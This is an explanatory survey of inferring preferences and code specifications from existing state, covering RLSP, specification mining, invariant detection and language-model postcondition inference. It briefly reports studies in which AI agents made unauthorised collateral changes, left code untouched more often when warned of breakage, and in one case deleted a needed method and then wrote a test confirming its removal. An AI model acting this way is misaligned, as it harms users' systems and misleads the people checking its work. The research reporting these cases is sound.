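| Batteries, easy | Reach the door, train running (both specified) | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
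| Batteries, hard | The same, but only the door specified | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Reach the door, vase intact | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, which keeps changing and doesn't help explain the state the robot found.

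In the apple world, the specified reward was zero everywhere. The basket was empty when Alice started and held two apples when the robot arrived, so the robot inferred that she wanted apples in it and kept picking them. The robot also inferred a small reward for just carrying an apple, though this did no harm here.

The train in the battery world stops after ten steps without a new battery, and the supply of batteries is never replenished. Alice had started with two batteries and put one into the train. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to run, and put in the other battery when the train needed it. It also inferred that she wanted to get rid of batteries, because that would explain the state almost as well. The robot behaved correctly, but with a different supply of batteries the second inference could have made it act wrongly.

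In the far-away vase example, Alice's shortest path went nowhere near the vase, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero. The robot's path went straight through the vase, and with almost no penalty for breaking it, the robot walked over it.

RLSP has this trouble partly because it keeps only the best set of weights. A weight of zero can mean that Alice doesn't care about vases or that the robot has no idea whether she does. With the whole posterior, as in inverse reward design, a robot could tell the two cases apart and plan for the worst case. Shah and colleagues wrote a version that samples from the posterior, but it was relatively noisy and slow.

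### Penalising change instead

Both penalties protected the far-away vase because they don't depend on what Alice did, so they are useful where people have left little evidence. But they also penalized putting a battery into the train, and neither gave the robot any reason to pick apples. According to Shah and colleagues, doing nothing is an appealing default because people have already arranged the world, so a robot that interferes is more likely to make things worse. RLSP uses the same fact to try to infer which changes people would mind.

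Recent tests of AI agents also need a rule for which changes count as damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with an explicit list of the changes the user authorised, and almost any other change counts as collateral damage. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal. In many of these runs, the request was ambiguous and the agent acted without asking. Among successful runs with clear requests, the figure was 4.1%.

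In one group of tasks, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the unauthorised change is a comment on the linked internal ticket. Some users would probably be glad of the comment. A list of authorised changes can't tell a welcome extra from an unwelcome one, which is the battery problem again. (The paper is clear that it measures whether agents stayed within their authorisation, and not how much harm they did.)

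Discouraging change can also lead an agent to do nothing. *TDAD* (2026) describes a coding agent that received a map of the tests its changes might break. It left the code unchanged in 26% of tasks, compared with 14% without the map, and the share of problems it solved fell from 31% to 29%. That may be worthwhile if breaking the program would do serious harm.

### Guessing where and when the past began

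In the tests above, the robot knew where Alice had started. Since a real robot usually won't, Shah and colleagues ran them again with every possible starting state equally likely. Most of the inferred weights became weaker. For example, if the basket might already have held two apples at the start, Alice may not have picked any. But the robot still behaved correctly in the first four worlds, and it now avoided the far-away vase as well. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest path would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase was now evidence that she had avoided it. This only works if the vase was in the way from some plausible starting point.

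The robot also has to guess how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too few steps, it learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too many, it usually still infers correctly what to leave alone, but it gets worse at inferring tasks. The longer a vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that Alice cares about it. But two apples after 100 steps suggest that she isn't very interested in apples.

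### Learning the features and simulating backwards

RLSP requires someone to supply the dynamics and a list of features by hand, and the world must be small enough to enumerate its states. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which relaxes some of these requirements.

Deep RLSP samples histories by working backwards from the observed state. One neural network predicts which action the person has just taken, and another predicts the state before that action. Repeating these predictions produces a history several steps long. Deep RLSP then simulates forwards from the start of that history, choosing actions as a person with the currently estimated reward weights would. It compares the features of the two runs and adjusts the weights to favour the features of the backward run.

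Suppose the current guess is that Alice likes breaking vases. The vase breaks in the forward run but is intact in the backward run, because the robot found it intact. The update therefore lowers the reward for broken vases, and the weights stop changing once the two runs agree.

Another network learns the features from other behaviour, such as random movement, by learning to turn each state into 30 numbers and rebuild the state from them. Lindner and colleagues didn't learn features from the observed state because a single example contains too little information. Doing so might just produce a reward for being in exactly that state.

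The method still needs a simulator for the forward runs. When a learned model replaced the simulator, the resulting rewards and behaviour didn't carry over to the actual environment. The tests in the original grid worlds, where Deep RLSP behaved the same way as RLSP, also kept the hand-coded features.

The main tests of Deep RLSP used simulated bodies with realistic physics. From a single state, which included the speed of each joint, Deep RLSP learned to balance a simulated cheetah on its front leg fairly well. It was less successful at running. With ten observed states, it scored 6,917 for running forwards, compared with 13,236 for a policy trained on the true reward.

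A much simpler method, which rewarded the cheetah for resembling the average observed state, scored 6,245 for running forwards. For running backwards it scored 12,829, well above Deep RLSP's 7,917. One snapshot of a running cheetah nearly defines the task, so working out how the cheetah got there adds little. But the simple method failed completely at balancing, and in the battery world it produced a reward that discouraged the robot from using up batteries.

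Lindner and colleagues simulated at most ten steps into the past, because errors in the backward models accumulated and results got worse with 30 steps. A home or a codebase has a far longer past. The researchers also point out that a messy room may only mean that its owner has been too busy to clean it.

### Inferring a goal from something half-built

If Alice has left a wall half-built, a helper has to infer what is missing as well as which things, like an intact vase, she wants left as they are. *AssistanceZero* studies this problem in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. An assistant tries to help a person build a house from a plan that the assistant can't see.

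There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, far too many to score one by one, so a neural network uses what has happened so far to estimate which type of block belongs at each position. The assistant then searches possible moves, using these estimates to predict how useful each would be. A correct change to a block earns a point, and an incorrect one loses one.

Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house, and the person's building actions fell from 245 to 179. A standard learning algorithm that had to learn prediction and action together built almost nothing. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to leave the blocks alone. Real players rated the first assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

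In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. A finished wall can't provide this kind of evidence, because it doesn't show which blocks someone rejected. The assistant had also trained on other houses from the same collection, so it started the game with a lot of information about what people tend to build.

*MindZero* (2026), which includes a construction task, notes that a late guess at the goal is of limited use, while an early wrong guess can do a lot of harm because the assistant builds towards the wrong thing. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes, and the person's next block can usually go either on top or at the side. How much the robot learns from that choice depends on the person's whole strategy. For example, someone who knows the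 robot is watching may place the most informative block first.

Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to arrange objects in places such as pantries and fridges, then tested whether models could finish a partly arranged space by putting the remaining objects where each person had put them. The best system used both the present arrangement and earlier ones by the same person, and matched 59% of the placements. A system that relied on one earlier arrangement matched 44%, and one that relied only on the present arrangement matched 37%. The systems differed in other ways too, so the extra evidence may not account for the whole gain.

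Some of the mismatches probably didn't matter, since people who rated the results tolerated most variations. But a single stray object, such as a coffee mug in the fridge, could mislead the best system. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) lists habitual convenience as one of four considerations behind where people put things. Someone may have left the mug in the fridge because they were holding it when they opened the door.

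### What survives in a repository

A repository is also a state that people have left behind. If a program's behaviour has survived many edits, it is a candidate frame property, meaning that a new change should probably preserve it. As with the vase, this inference needs more than age. The edits must have had a real chance of breaking the behaviour, and somebody must have been likely to notice and repair the damage.

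The Italian branch in `normalize_phone` resembles the apples in the basket, because it wouldn't be there unless someone had made an effort. Some of the function's other behaviour is more like the far-away vase. If a caller passes the French number `+33 1 23 45 67 89`, which already has its country code, the function drops the plus sign and puts another `+33` in front, giving `+3333123456789`. This behaviour is as old as the function, but if no caller has ever passed a number in that form, its survival isn't evidence that anyone wants it.

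Code that nobody has run yet can matter later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a scheduling module work under Python 3. The human developer had defined replacements for some outdated names once, for the whole module. The agent rewrote only the places its task exercised, and the tests passed. Later commits added code that relied on the module-wide definitions. When the agent worked on an unrelated feature, eight of ten tests failed because those names didn't exist.

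Some code also stays in a project although nobody wants it. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into newer versions, where it made tests fail. They hid the project history and asked agents to remove the obsolete code while keeping everything the program still needed. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, fully succeeded in 23% of the 200 tasks. In one case, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still used, then wrote a test confirming that the method was gone.

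RepoClean breaks the assumption behind RLSP by design, because the researchers added obsolete code that no developer wanted. Real projects contain leftovers too, so a function's presence is fairly weak evidence that anyone wants it. When asked only for a repair, the three models that Yuan and colleagues tested mostly left the obsolete code alone. The share of obsolete lines they deleted was 28 to 37 percentage points lower than when they were explicitly told to clean up.

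Conversely, people may depend on something that nobody arranged. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but didn't put there, so RLSP wouldn't infer that they want it. Similarly, a program may depend on the order in which a library happens to return its results, even though no line in the repository shows any effort to secure that order.

Agents now create a growing part of the state that is left behind. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each starting in a fresh conversation on the code left by the previous request. Depending on the model, agents broke a previously passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts, and the test usually covered behaviour they had added earlier in the chain. Because that behaviour was so new, its survival was little evidence that people wanted it, but someone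 had asked for it.

Only 14% to 33% of the failing tests ever passed again, which means many mistakes survived later requests. In a repository that agents have edited without checks, an old mistake can look as well established as an old requirement.

Even correctly inferred preferences can conflict with the request, because they tend to favour leaving things as they are, while almost every request is for a change. RLSP adds the inferred reward to the reward for the requested task, but the right balance between them is hard to know in advance. Shah and colleagues suggest separating the task Alice was pursuing from the frame properties she respected, perhaps by assuming that several people with different tasks shared the same frame. A repository with many contributors fits that assumption well. One person came to fix billing and another to add a country, and whatever they all took care to preserve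 is probably part of the frame. The current files show only the combined result, so an agent would need to see the separate changes to identify what they all preserved.

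## Mining specifications from code and program runs

A large program repeats the same decisions many times. If it opens files in four hundred places and closes them afterwards in nearly every case, a reader can infer that it should close its files, even though nobody wrote the rule down. Specification mining automates this inference. It works from source code or from traces, which are records of what a program did while it ran, such as the functions it called and the values it passed to them.

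Three papers from 2001 and 2002 introduced methods that later researchers built on. One method learns the correct order of calls from traces, another discards any candidate rule that a run violates, and the third looks for code that differs from what most other code does.

### Learning the correct order of calls

Many software libraries work only if a program calls their functions in the right order. To accept network connections, for example, a program has to create a socket (one end of a connection), attach it to an address, start listening, accept each connection, read and write data, and close everything it opened. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) built a tool that learns such an order from programs that already use the library.

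In "Mining Specifications", Ammons, Bodík and Larus used traces of program runs because a program with a bug still behaves correctly most of the time. Their example program fails to close its socket under a certain condition. The source code contains the faulty path alongside the correct ones, but if the condition is rare, most traces don't include it.

The tool first replaces each library function with a version that also logs the call. A trace might show `socket` returning 7, `bind` and `listen` then receiving 7, and `accept` receiving 7 and returning 8. The tool links calls that pass a value along, which separates the calls on connection 8 from those on a later connection 10. An expert has to specify which arguments matter for this linking. The tool then cuts the trace into short scenarios around a call that the user picks, such as `accept`, and replaces the numbers with names like x and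 y so that two connections that went identically look the same.

Finally, a learning algorithm turns the scenarios into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows labeled with calls. Every path from start to finish is an allowed order of calls. The algorithm merges states that tend to lead to the same next few calls, so a few examples of repeated reading can become a loop that allows any number of reads.

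The tool also deletes arrows that a run is unlikely to take. It estimates how likely a run is to use each arrow at all, rather than relying on raw counts, because a run may go round a loop thousands of times but enter it only once.

Ammons and colleagues tested this on programs for X11, a window system. Under a copy-and-paste rule in its manual, a program that claims ownership of the selected material must pass along the time of the event that triggered the claim. When the researchers used all the traces at once, the tool couldn't find the rule, because several programs broke it. They then mined a rule from one trace that looked correct and checked the other programs against it one by one. Whenever a trace failed, an expert either rejected it or made the rule more general by adding the trace to the training set.

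The final automaton closely matched the manual, but the expert had to inspect 12 of the 16 traces and know what a correct one looked like. Five programs broke the rule. Two had bugs, and the other three used the copy-and-paste mechanism for their own communication, which the rule was never meant to cover. A miner that relies on frequency can't separate bugs from legitimate exceptions, because both are rare.

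### Proposing invariants and trying to break them

An invariant is a condition, such as "this index is never larger than the length of the list", that holds whenever a program reaches a certain point. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that finds invariants by elimination.

Daikon has a fixed list of templates, such as "x is constant", "x ≤ y", "y = ax + b" and "the elements of this list never decrease". At the start and end of each function, it fills in the templates with the available variables and checks the resulting candidates against the values recorded in test runs. It discards a candidate after a single violation, so it is much stricter than the automaton learner, which can ignore a few odd runs.

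In one test, Daikon analysed a textbook program that adds up the numbers in an array. The researchers ran the program on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements. Daikon recovered the textbook's condition that the result equals the sum of the array. It also found that the variable N always equals the length of the array, which the program needs but the textbook's formal specification omitted. However, it reported that N is always between 7 and 13, which was true only because of the arrays the researchers chose. This condition disappeared when they used more varied lengths.

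A similar problem appears in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007), which describes a later version with 75 kinds of invariant. Daikon reported that items on a stack (a list that adds and removes items at one end) are never null, Java's value for "nothing". The stack allows nulls, but the tests had never put one on it. Daikon estimates how likely each pattern is to arise by chance and reports only the unlikely ones. This can remove coincidences, but it doesn't help when the tests consistently leave something out.

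The same thing could happen with `normalize_phone`. Runs with French phone numbers, however many there were, would support the invariant that the first digit after the country code is never zero, but a single Rome landline would refute it. An agent that inferred rules only from the French runs would have a seemingly good reason to delete the Italian branch, because that branch violates the invariant.

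### Inferring rules from what most code does

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for rules in source code without running it. This suited operating systems, because much of their code controls devices that any one laboratory is unlikely to own.

The method infers programmers' beliefs from their code. If a line divides by z, its author presumably believed that z isn't zero. One Linux driver checked whether `card`, a pointer (the address of some data), was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing. If it was null, the driver printed an error message that included the card's number, which it looked up through the same pointer, so printing the message would crash the system. The two lines imply opposite beliefs about `card`, so at least one must be wrong, and a tool can report the contradiction without knowing which. Checks of this kind found 205 bugs in one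 version of Linux, with 40 false alarms.

Other patterns only suggest a belief. If a call to `lock` comes before a call to `unlock`, the programmer may think the two belong together, or the order may be a coincidence. The tool provisionally treats every plausible pair as a rule, counts how often the code follows each one, and uses the counts to rank the violations.

The ranking needs two counts: n, the number of places where the rule could apply, and e, the number where the code follows it. In data mining, e is the rule's support and e ÷ n is its confidence. (Some authors define support as a share of the whole data set instead.) A rule followed in 3 of 4 places has a support of 3 and a confidence of 75%. Confidence is misleading by itself, because a rule followed in the only place where it could apply has a confidence of 100%. Engler and colleagues combine the two counts in one statistic:

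z = (e/n − p₀) ÷ √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) ÷ n)

Here p₀ is the share of places expected to follow the rule, usually set to 0.9. The top of the formula is the observed share minus p₀. The bottom is the standard error, which measures how much the share would typically vary by chance in a sample of n places. So z is how many standard errors the observed share is above or below p₀.

For a rule followed in 999 of 1,000 places, the numerator is 0.999 − 0.9 = 0.099 and the denominator is √(0.09 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, so z ≈ 10.4. For a rule followed in 3 of 4 places, the numerator is 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15 and the denominator is √(0.09 ÷ 4) = 0.15, so z = −1.0.

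| Support (e) | Places where the rule could apply (n) | Confidence | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 999 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 10.4 |
| 99 | 100 | 99% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 75% | −1.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 33% | −3.3 |
| 750 | 1,000 | 75% | −15.8 |

The rows with 3 of 4 and 1 of 3 come from a small example in the paper. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. One variable is used four times, three with the lock held, and another is used three times, once with the lock held. Engler and colleagues conclude that the lock probably protects the first variable, so its one unprotected use is probably a bug. The formula also ranks the first variable above the second, but in a real system it would rank far below a rule with hundreds of examples.

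The z value ranks the violations so that people can start at the top of the list and stop when there are too many false alarms. It doesn't give the probability that a rule is correct. The researchers first tried accepting every rule above a fixed threshold, but a low threshold produced too many false alarms and a high one found nothing interesting.

They were also looking for bugs, so they had little use for a rule that the code always follows, but such a rule would be very useful to a coding agent about to add another call to a function.

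### How many mined rules are real

With this ranking, Engler and colleagues found 195 places in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD where code failed to check whether a function had succeeded, along with 37 false alarms. A search of Linux for calls that should come in pairs found 23 errors, with 11 false alarms. But these figures cover only violations near the top of the list, and in the search for pairs the tool also favoured functions with suggestive names, such as "lock" and "unlock".

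The results are much worse when measured by how many of the mined rules are real. *Specification Mining With Few False Positives* (Le Goues and Weimer, 2009) reports results for rules of the form "b must follow a" in seven Java programs totaling 866,000 lines. Without human guidance, such as a list of important functions, the method from *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* produced 13 real rules and 2,508 false ones.

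Le Goues and Weimer blame this partly on miners treating all code as equally good evidence. They compare it to learning English grammar from students' essays without asking which students are passing. Their miner gives more weight to code that seems trustworthy. It measures how recently and how often each line has changed, whether the line was copied from elsewhere, how readable it is, and how much of the project its last author wrote. It also estimates how often the program would follow each path through the code, whether that path is possible, and how many other paths there are. They set the weight of each measure using rules they had already judged real or false.

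| Miner | Real rules | False rules | Share false | Violations found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts only | 13 | 2,508 | 99% | 50 |
| Earlier miner that focuses on error handling | 68 | 567 | 89% | 426 |
| Trustworthiness, balanced version | 49 | 107 | 69% | 740 |
| Trustworthiness, cautious version | 20 | 1 | 5% | 265 |

This amounts to using a different β for each piece of code in the noisy-choice formula. The most informative measure was how often a path was likely to run, followed by whether the code was a copy. Copying can also spread mistakes. Engler and colleagues found one locking error copied and pasted into five drivers, and another faulty fragment into twenty places. The share of the project that the last author had written made no measurable difference, which surprised Le Goues and Weimer.

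Choosing good code also helped the earlier miner. It found 75 real rules in the full set of traces and as many in the most trustworthy 60%, but only 56 when 40% of the traces were discarded at random.

The cautious version achieves its 5% by reporting very few rules, about three real ones per program. An agent that relied on it would rarely be misled, but would miss most of the rules it needed. The balanced version might be more useful if the agent treats a mined rule as a reason to look more closely, since a false rule then wastes only some time. An agent that edits code to fit every mined rule would need the cautious version.

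Deutschbein (2021) notes in *Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs* that as miners become able to express more kinds of rules, they can produce far more rules than human designers can reasonably consider. The miners also don't distinguish rules that matter for security from rules about ordinary correct operation.

### Formulas from good and bad runs

Many recent miners write their rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The main ones are X ("at the next step"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). For example, G(open → F close) means that whenever the program opens a file, it eventually closes one.

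*What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys ways to find such formulas. Given sets of good and bad traces, the usual task is to find the smallest formula that is true of every good trace and false of every bad one. Without the size requirement, a formula could list the differences between the given traces, which would be useless for judging a new trace.

One common method uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a set of conditions. The conditions describe a formula of size n that fits all the traces. The method starts with n = 1 and increases n until the solver finds a solution, so the first formula it finds is as small as possible.

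Suppose the good traces are "open, read, close" and "open, close", and the only bad trace is "open, read". The smallest formula that separates the good traces from the bad one is F close, or "the program eventually closes the file". This is correct but incomplete, because a program that closes the file before opening it also satisfies the formula. The miner would need a bad trace of that kind to learn that the order matters.

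If some of the labels may be wrong, the miner can look for a small formula that misclassifies as few traces as possible. Learning from good traces alone is harder, because the smallest formula that fits them is "true". One solution is to set a maximum size and look for a formula that fits the traces, where no stricter formula within that size also fits them. Most repositories are probably closer to having only good traces, since passing tests record correct behaviour and people rarely save failed runs.

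A miner given both successful and failed runs can still learn a wrong rule that happens to fit them. In *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026), a player in a grid game has to reach a goal without falling into any of three holes. From two successful runs and two failures, the miner correctly learned that the player must eventually reach the goal. It also learned that the player must never move up, because that fit all four runs. A program that obeyed both rules walked straight down into a hole. With this failure added, the miner learned to avoid two of the holes, and after a fall into the third it learned the right rule. These failures do no harm in a game, but an agent working on a company's billing system could do serious damage if it had to break missing rules to discover them.

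### What the code does and what it should do

All these methods use what programs do as evidence of what they should do. Engler and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that programmers are usually right. That is reasonable for a rule like "release the lock", which hundreds of people have followed independently, but common behaviour can also be out of date. In one commercial system, four places checked whether a function called `GetFrame` had failed, although by then it could not fail and never returned at all. Programmers had written checks for an early version that could fail, and later programmers modelled their own code on those checks.

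A mistake can also produce a false rule. The Linux function `seg_alloc` unusually signalled failure by returning an error code encoded as a pointer. One caller wrongly tested the result for null, so the tool inferred that callers should test for null and flagged another caller that used the proper test. When the researchers investigated this false alarm, they found the faulty caller, which could corrupt memory. They describe the error as one of the worst they had seen. An agent that automatically made the code conform to the mined rule would instead have broken the correct caller.

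The Italian branch in `normalize_phone` is unusual but correct. Suppose the company had a separate function for each of 100 countries, and 99 of those functions dropped the leading zero. The z statistic for "drop the zero" would be 3.0, so the Italian function would appear on the list as a possible error. The counts can't show that the difference is intentional.

### Language models as a source of candidate rules

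A language model can use general knowledge, such as how telephone numbers work, as well as counts to propose rules. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) describes Oca, a tool that replaces Daikon's templates with a language model. The model reads the source code and suggests invariants for the start and end of each function. Oca then runs the existing tests and keeps the invariants that are evaluated at least once and are never false.

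One example is a function in Spring, a widely used Java framework, that converts a collection of values to another type. Oca found that if the collection already has a suitable type, the function returns it unchanged. Daikon reported only that the function doesn't change a certain internal field, which is true but doesn't explain what the function is for. On average, 28% of the invariants Oca kept included calls to the project's own functions, which Daikon's templates can't express.

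When Arvan and colleagues checked samples by hand, 18% of Oca's invariants were false in general, compared with 76% of Daikon's. When they used the invariants to test programs on automatically generated inputs, Oca's exposed 9 of 25 real bugs and Daikon's exposed 4. Oca took 566 minutes in total, compared with 2,817 for Daikon. Oca lets a candidate invariant call any function, which is a drawback when the function changes the program's data. If a test starts failing, Oca searches for the responsible candidate and disables it, but it can't detect a change that doesn't make a test fail.

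Language models can also help find the faulty line in a program. In *SemLoc* (2026), constraints written by language models ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs, compared with 3.8% for Daikon's invariants. The models wrote an average of 3.4 constraints per program, while Daikon produced 78 invariants. Adding Daikon's invariants to the constraints from one model, gpt-oss-120b, reduced accuracy from 38.4% to 31.1%, because many of the invariants pointed to lines unrelated to the fault. The comparison favours the models, since they were given the failing tests and Daikon was given only passing runs. The results still illustrate how generalising from a program's past behaviour differs from stating its intended behaviour.

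A rule must also specify which inputs it applies to. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) had language models infer contracts, which set conditions on both a function's inputs and its result, from function names and documentation. Verifiers, which search for inputs that break a rule, raised fewer false alarms when they had both conditions. In one example, a function that finds prime factors assumes an input greater than 1. Without that condition, a verifier reported a bug for the input 1, although the function was correct.

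Researchers in automatic program repair had already begun to use inferred intent. *SpecRover* (2024) introduced an agent that worked from a bug report. As the agent searched the code, a language model described what the relevant functions were supposed to do, and the agent used these descriptions to write its repair. Another model then reviewed the repair. The inferred specification could differ from the program's current behaviour, which is necessary when the program is wrong.

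Oca has less room for such a difference because it discards any candidate that a test run violates. If the model proposes the correct rule and the code breaks it during a test, Oca discards a rule that a developer would want to know about. Passing the tests can also be weak evidence for a rule. Suppose the model proposes that `normalize_phone` must keep the leading zero whenever the country is Italy. If the only test uses a French number, the rule passes, but it would also pass if an agent deleted the Italian branch.

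## Docstrings, comments and names

Mining tools infer rules from what programs do, but programmers often write their rules down. For example, a comment above the Linux function `free_irq` warns programmers not to call it from interrupt context, the state in which the system responds to a signal from a device. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) cite this rule in *iComment* as one that is hard to infer from the code, even with advanced mining methods. At the time, Linux had about a million lines of comments and five million lines of code.

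A comment can describe what a program should do even when the program does something else. But a computer can't run an English sentence, so researchers have looked for ways to turn comments and docstrings into conditions it can check.

### Turning a docstring into a check

The docstring of `normalize_phone` contains the sentences "Return the number in international form" and "Returns None for unparseable input". We can translate them into a postcondition, a condition that must hold whenever the function finishes. The result must be either `None` or a plus sign followed by the right country code and more digits.

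An ordinary test would check this for one phone number. A property-based test checks it for many inputs that a program generates. In Python, programmers can write one with a library called Hypothesis:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

numbers = st.text("0123456789 ()-", min_size=8, max_size=20)

@given(numbers, st.sampled_from(sorted(CODES)))
def test_international_form(raw, country):
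    result = normalize_phone(raw, country)
    assert result is None or (
        result.startswith("+" + CODES[country])
        and result[1:].isdigit()
    )
```

The condition after `assert` is the postcondition. The line that defines `numbers` limits the inputs to digits, spaces, brackets and hyphens. If the test used random text instead, hardly any input would contain six digits, so the function would nearly always return `None` and the test would pass without checking much.

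The present function passes this test, but so does a version without the Italian branch. That version turns the Rome number `06 1234 5678` into `+39612345678`, which has a plus sign, the right country code and nothing else but digits. Catching the mistake takes a stricter reading of "international form":

```python
@given(numbers)
def test_italian_digits_survive(raw):
    digits = "".join(ch for ch in raw if ch in "0123456789")
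    assert normalize_phone(raw, "IT") in (None, "+39" + digits)
```

Without the branch, this test fails on any input that has at least six digits and starts with a zero. But the docstring doesn't mention Italy, so an agent would need other evidence to write it.

"Unparseable" is even less clear. Given the French number `01 23 45 67 89 ext. 12`, the function adds the extension to the end and returns `+3312345678912`. Perhaps it should return `None`, but the docstring doesn't settle this.

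### From word patterns to language models

Tan and colleagues' tool, iComment, handled one topic at a time, such as locks. People labelled a small share of the comments, and a learning algorithm used these examples to recognise rules such as "the caller must hold this lock" in the rest. The tool then filled in the name of the lock and checked whether the code followed the rule. It extracted 1,832 rules from Linux and three other large programs, with at least 90.8% accuracy.

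*Translating Code Comments to Procedure Specifications* (Blasi, Goffi and colleagues, 2018) presents Jdoctor, a tool that covers more kinds of rule. It reads Javadoc, a format for Java comments that has separate tags for a function's inputs, result and the errors it can raise. Jdoctor first turns fragments into full sentences, for instance by adding a missing subject to "Will never be null". It then splits each sentence into subjects and predicates, matches the subjects to variables and the predicates to operations, and assembles the matches into Java code. For example, it translates a comment that a probability called `fpp` "must be positive and less than 1.0" into `fpp > 0 && fpp < 1.0`.

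On 829 comments from six projects, 92% of Jdoctor's translations were correct, and it produced 83% of the translations it should have. It did worse on descriptions of results, at 71% and 69% respectively. Checking "the sorted array", for example, requires a loop, and Jdoctor couldn't write loops.

The practical gains were small. When Blasi and colleagues added Jdoctor's conditions to a tool that generates tests, the verdict changed for only 123 of nearly 44,000 tests. Of those, 85 had seemed to pass but now failed, and several of these failures came from mistranslated comments. *Automated Test Generation from Program Documentation Encoded in Code Comments* (2025) later used Jdoctor's conditions as goals for the test generator as well as to judge the results.

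Language models removed the need for hand-built translation steps. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) gave models the docstrings of 164 small Python problems and asked for postconditions. They counted a postcondition as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test input. They also measured how many faulty programs each one rejected, because a condition such as "the result is a number" can be correct but nearly useless.

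GPT-4's postconditions were correct more often when the prompt asked for just one aspect of the function's behaviour than when it asked for all of it (77% versus 63%), but the correct ones rejected fewer of the faulty programs (an average of 52% versus 85%). Almost half of the postconditions in a hand-labelled sample checked the result's type, which was the weakest kind of check.

Endres and colleagues also tried the method on 525 real bugs in Java projects, and the postconditions caught 64 of them. In one case, a text-wrapping function had a comment describing `width` as the number of characters per line. GPT-4 turned the comment into a check that no line is longer than `width`, and the faulty program failed it. Oca would have discarded this check if an existing test run had produced an overlong line.

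These models are now old, and newer ones probably translate better, but they still can't recover what the author left out. In *Doc2OracLL* (2024), Javadoc comments helped a model predict a test's correct result when they described the method's purpose or return value.

### An agent that tests what the documentation describes

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave the whole job to a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.1. The agent reads a Python module's source code, docstrings and function signatures (the names of the functions and their inputs). It also reads the code that calls each function to learn which inputs are realistic. It then proposes properties and writes and runs Hypothesis tests for them. When a test fails, the agent must decide whether it found a bug or misunderstood the function.

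The prompt suggests several kinds of property to look for, including that decoding an encoded value returns the original and that a fast version of a function agrees with a simple one. The second suits the request to make `normalize_phone` faster, because an agent could keep the old version and compare the two on thousands of generated numbers. If the new version dropped the Italian zero, the comparison would fail even if the agent knew nothing about Italian phone numbers. Requiring the two versions to match would also preserve every existing bug.

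The agent is prompted to test a property only if the docstring, the comments or the way other code uses the function strongly supports it, not merely because the property seems true.

The agent wrote 984 bug reports on 100 Python packages. Maaz and colleagues removed the 20% that a model had scored lowest and reviewed a random sample of 50 from the rest. They judged 56% of the sample to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the developers. Under a stricter scoring guide, 21 reports received top marks, of which 18 were valid and 17 worth reporting. At the 56% rate, the cost was about $10 per valid bug.

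The agent found a real bug in `slice_dictionary`, a function that should split a dictionary (a table of names and values) into pieces. It tested whether the combined pieces matched the original, and they didn't, because the function kept returning the first piece. In NumPy, a widely used numerical library, the agent found a function that sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution with only positive values. The developers accepted fixes for both bugs.

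Some of the agent's false alarms came from misunderstanding what a function was for. For example, it reported that `easter`, a function in a date library, sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The developers replied that this was intended, because the function can also give dates in the older Julian calendar, but agreed it was confusing.

People find such cases difficult too. Before the two reviewers discussed their verdicts, their agreement score was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Newer models probably write fewer faulty tests, but they would still have to find out what the developers intended.

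### How formal a recovered intention should be

In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri describes several levels at which someone can write down an intention so that a computer can check it. The table applies them to the phone-number example.

| Level | What it could be for `normalize_phone` | How a computer uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | `06 1234 5678` in Italy becomes `+390612345678` | Runs the function once |
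| Code contract | The result is `None` or a plus sign, the country code and digits | Checks the condition whenever the function runs |
| Logical contract | The same condition, for every possible input | Tries to prove it without running the function |
| Domain-specific language | A complete set of numbering rules in a special notation | Generates the function from the rules |

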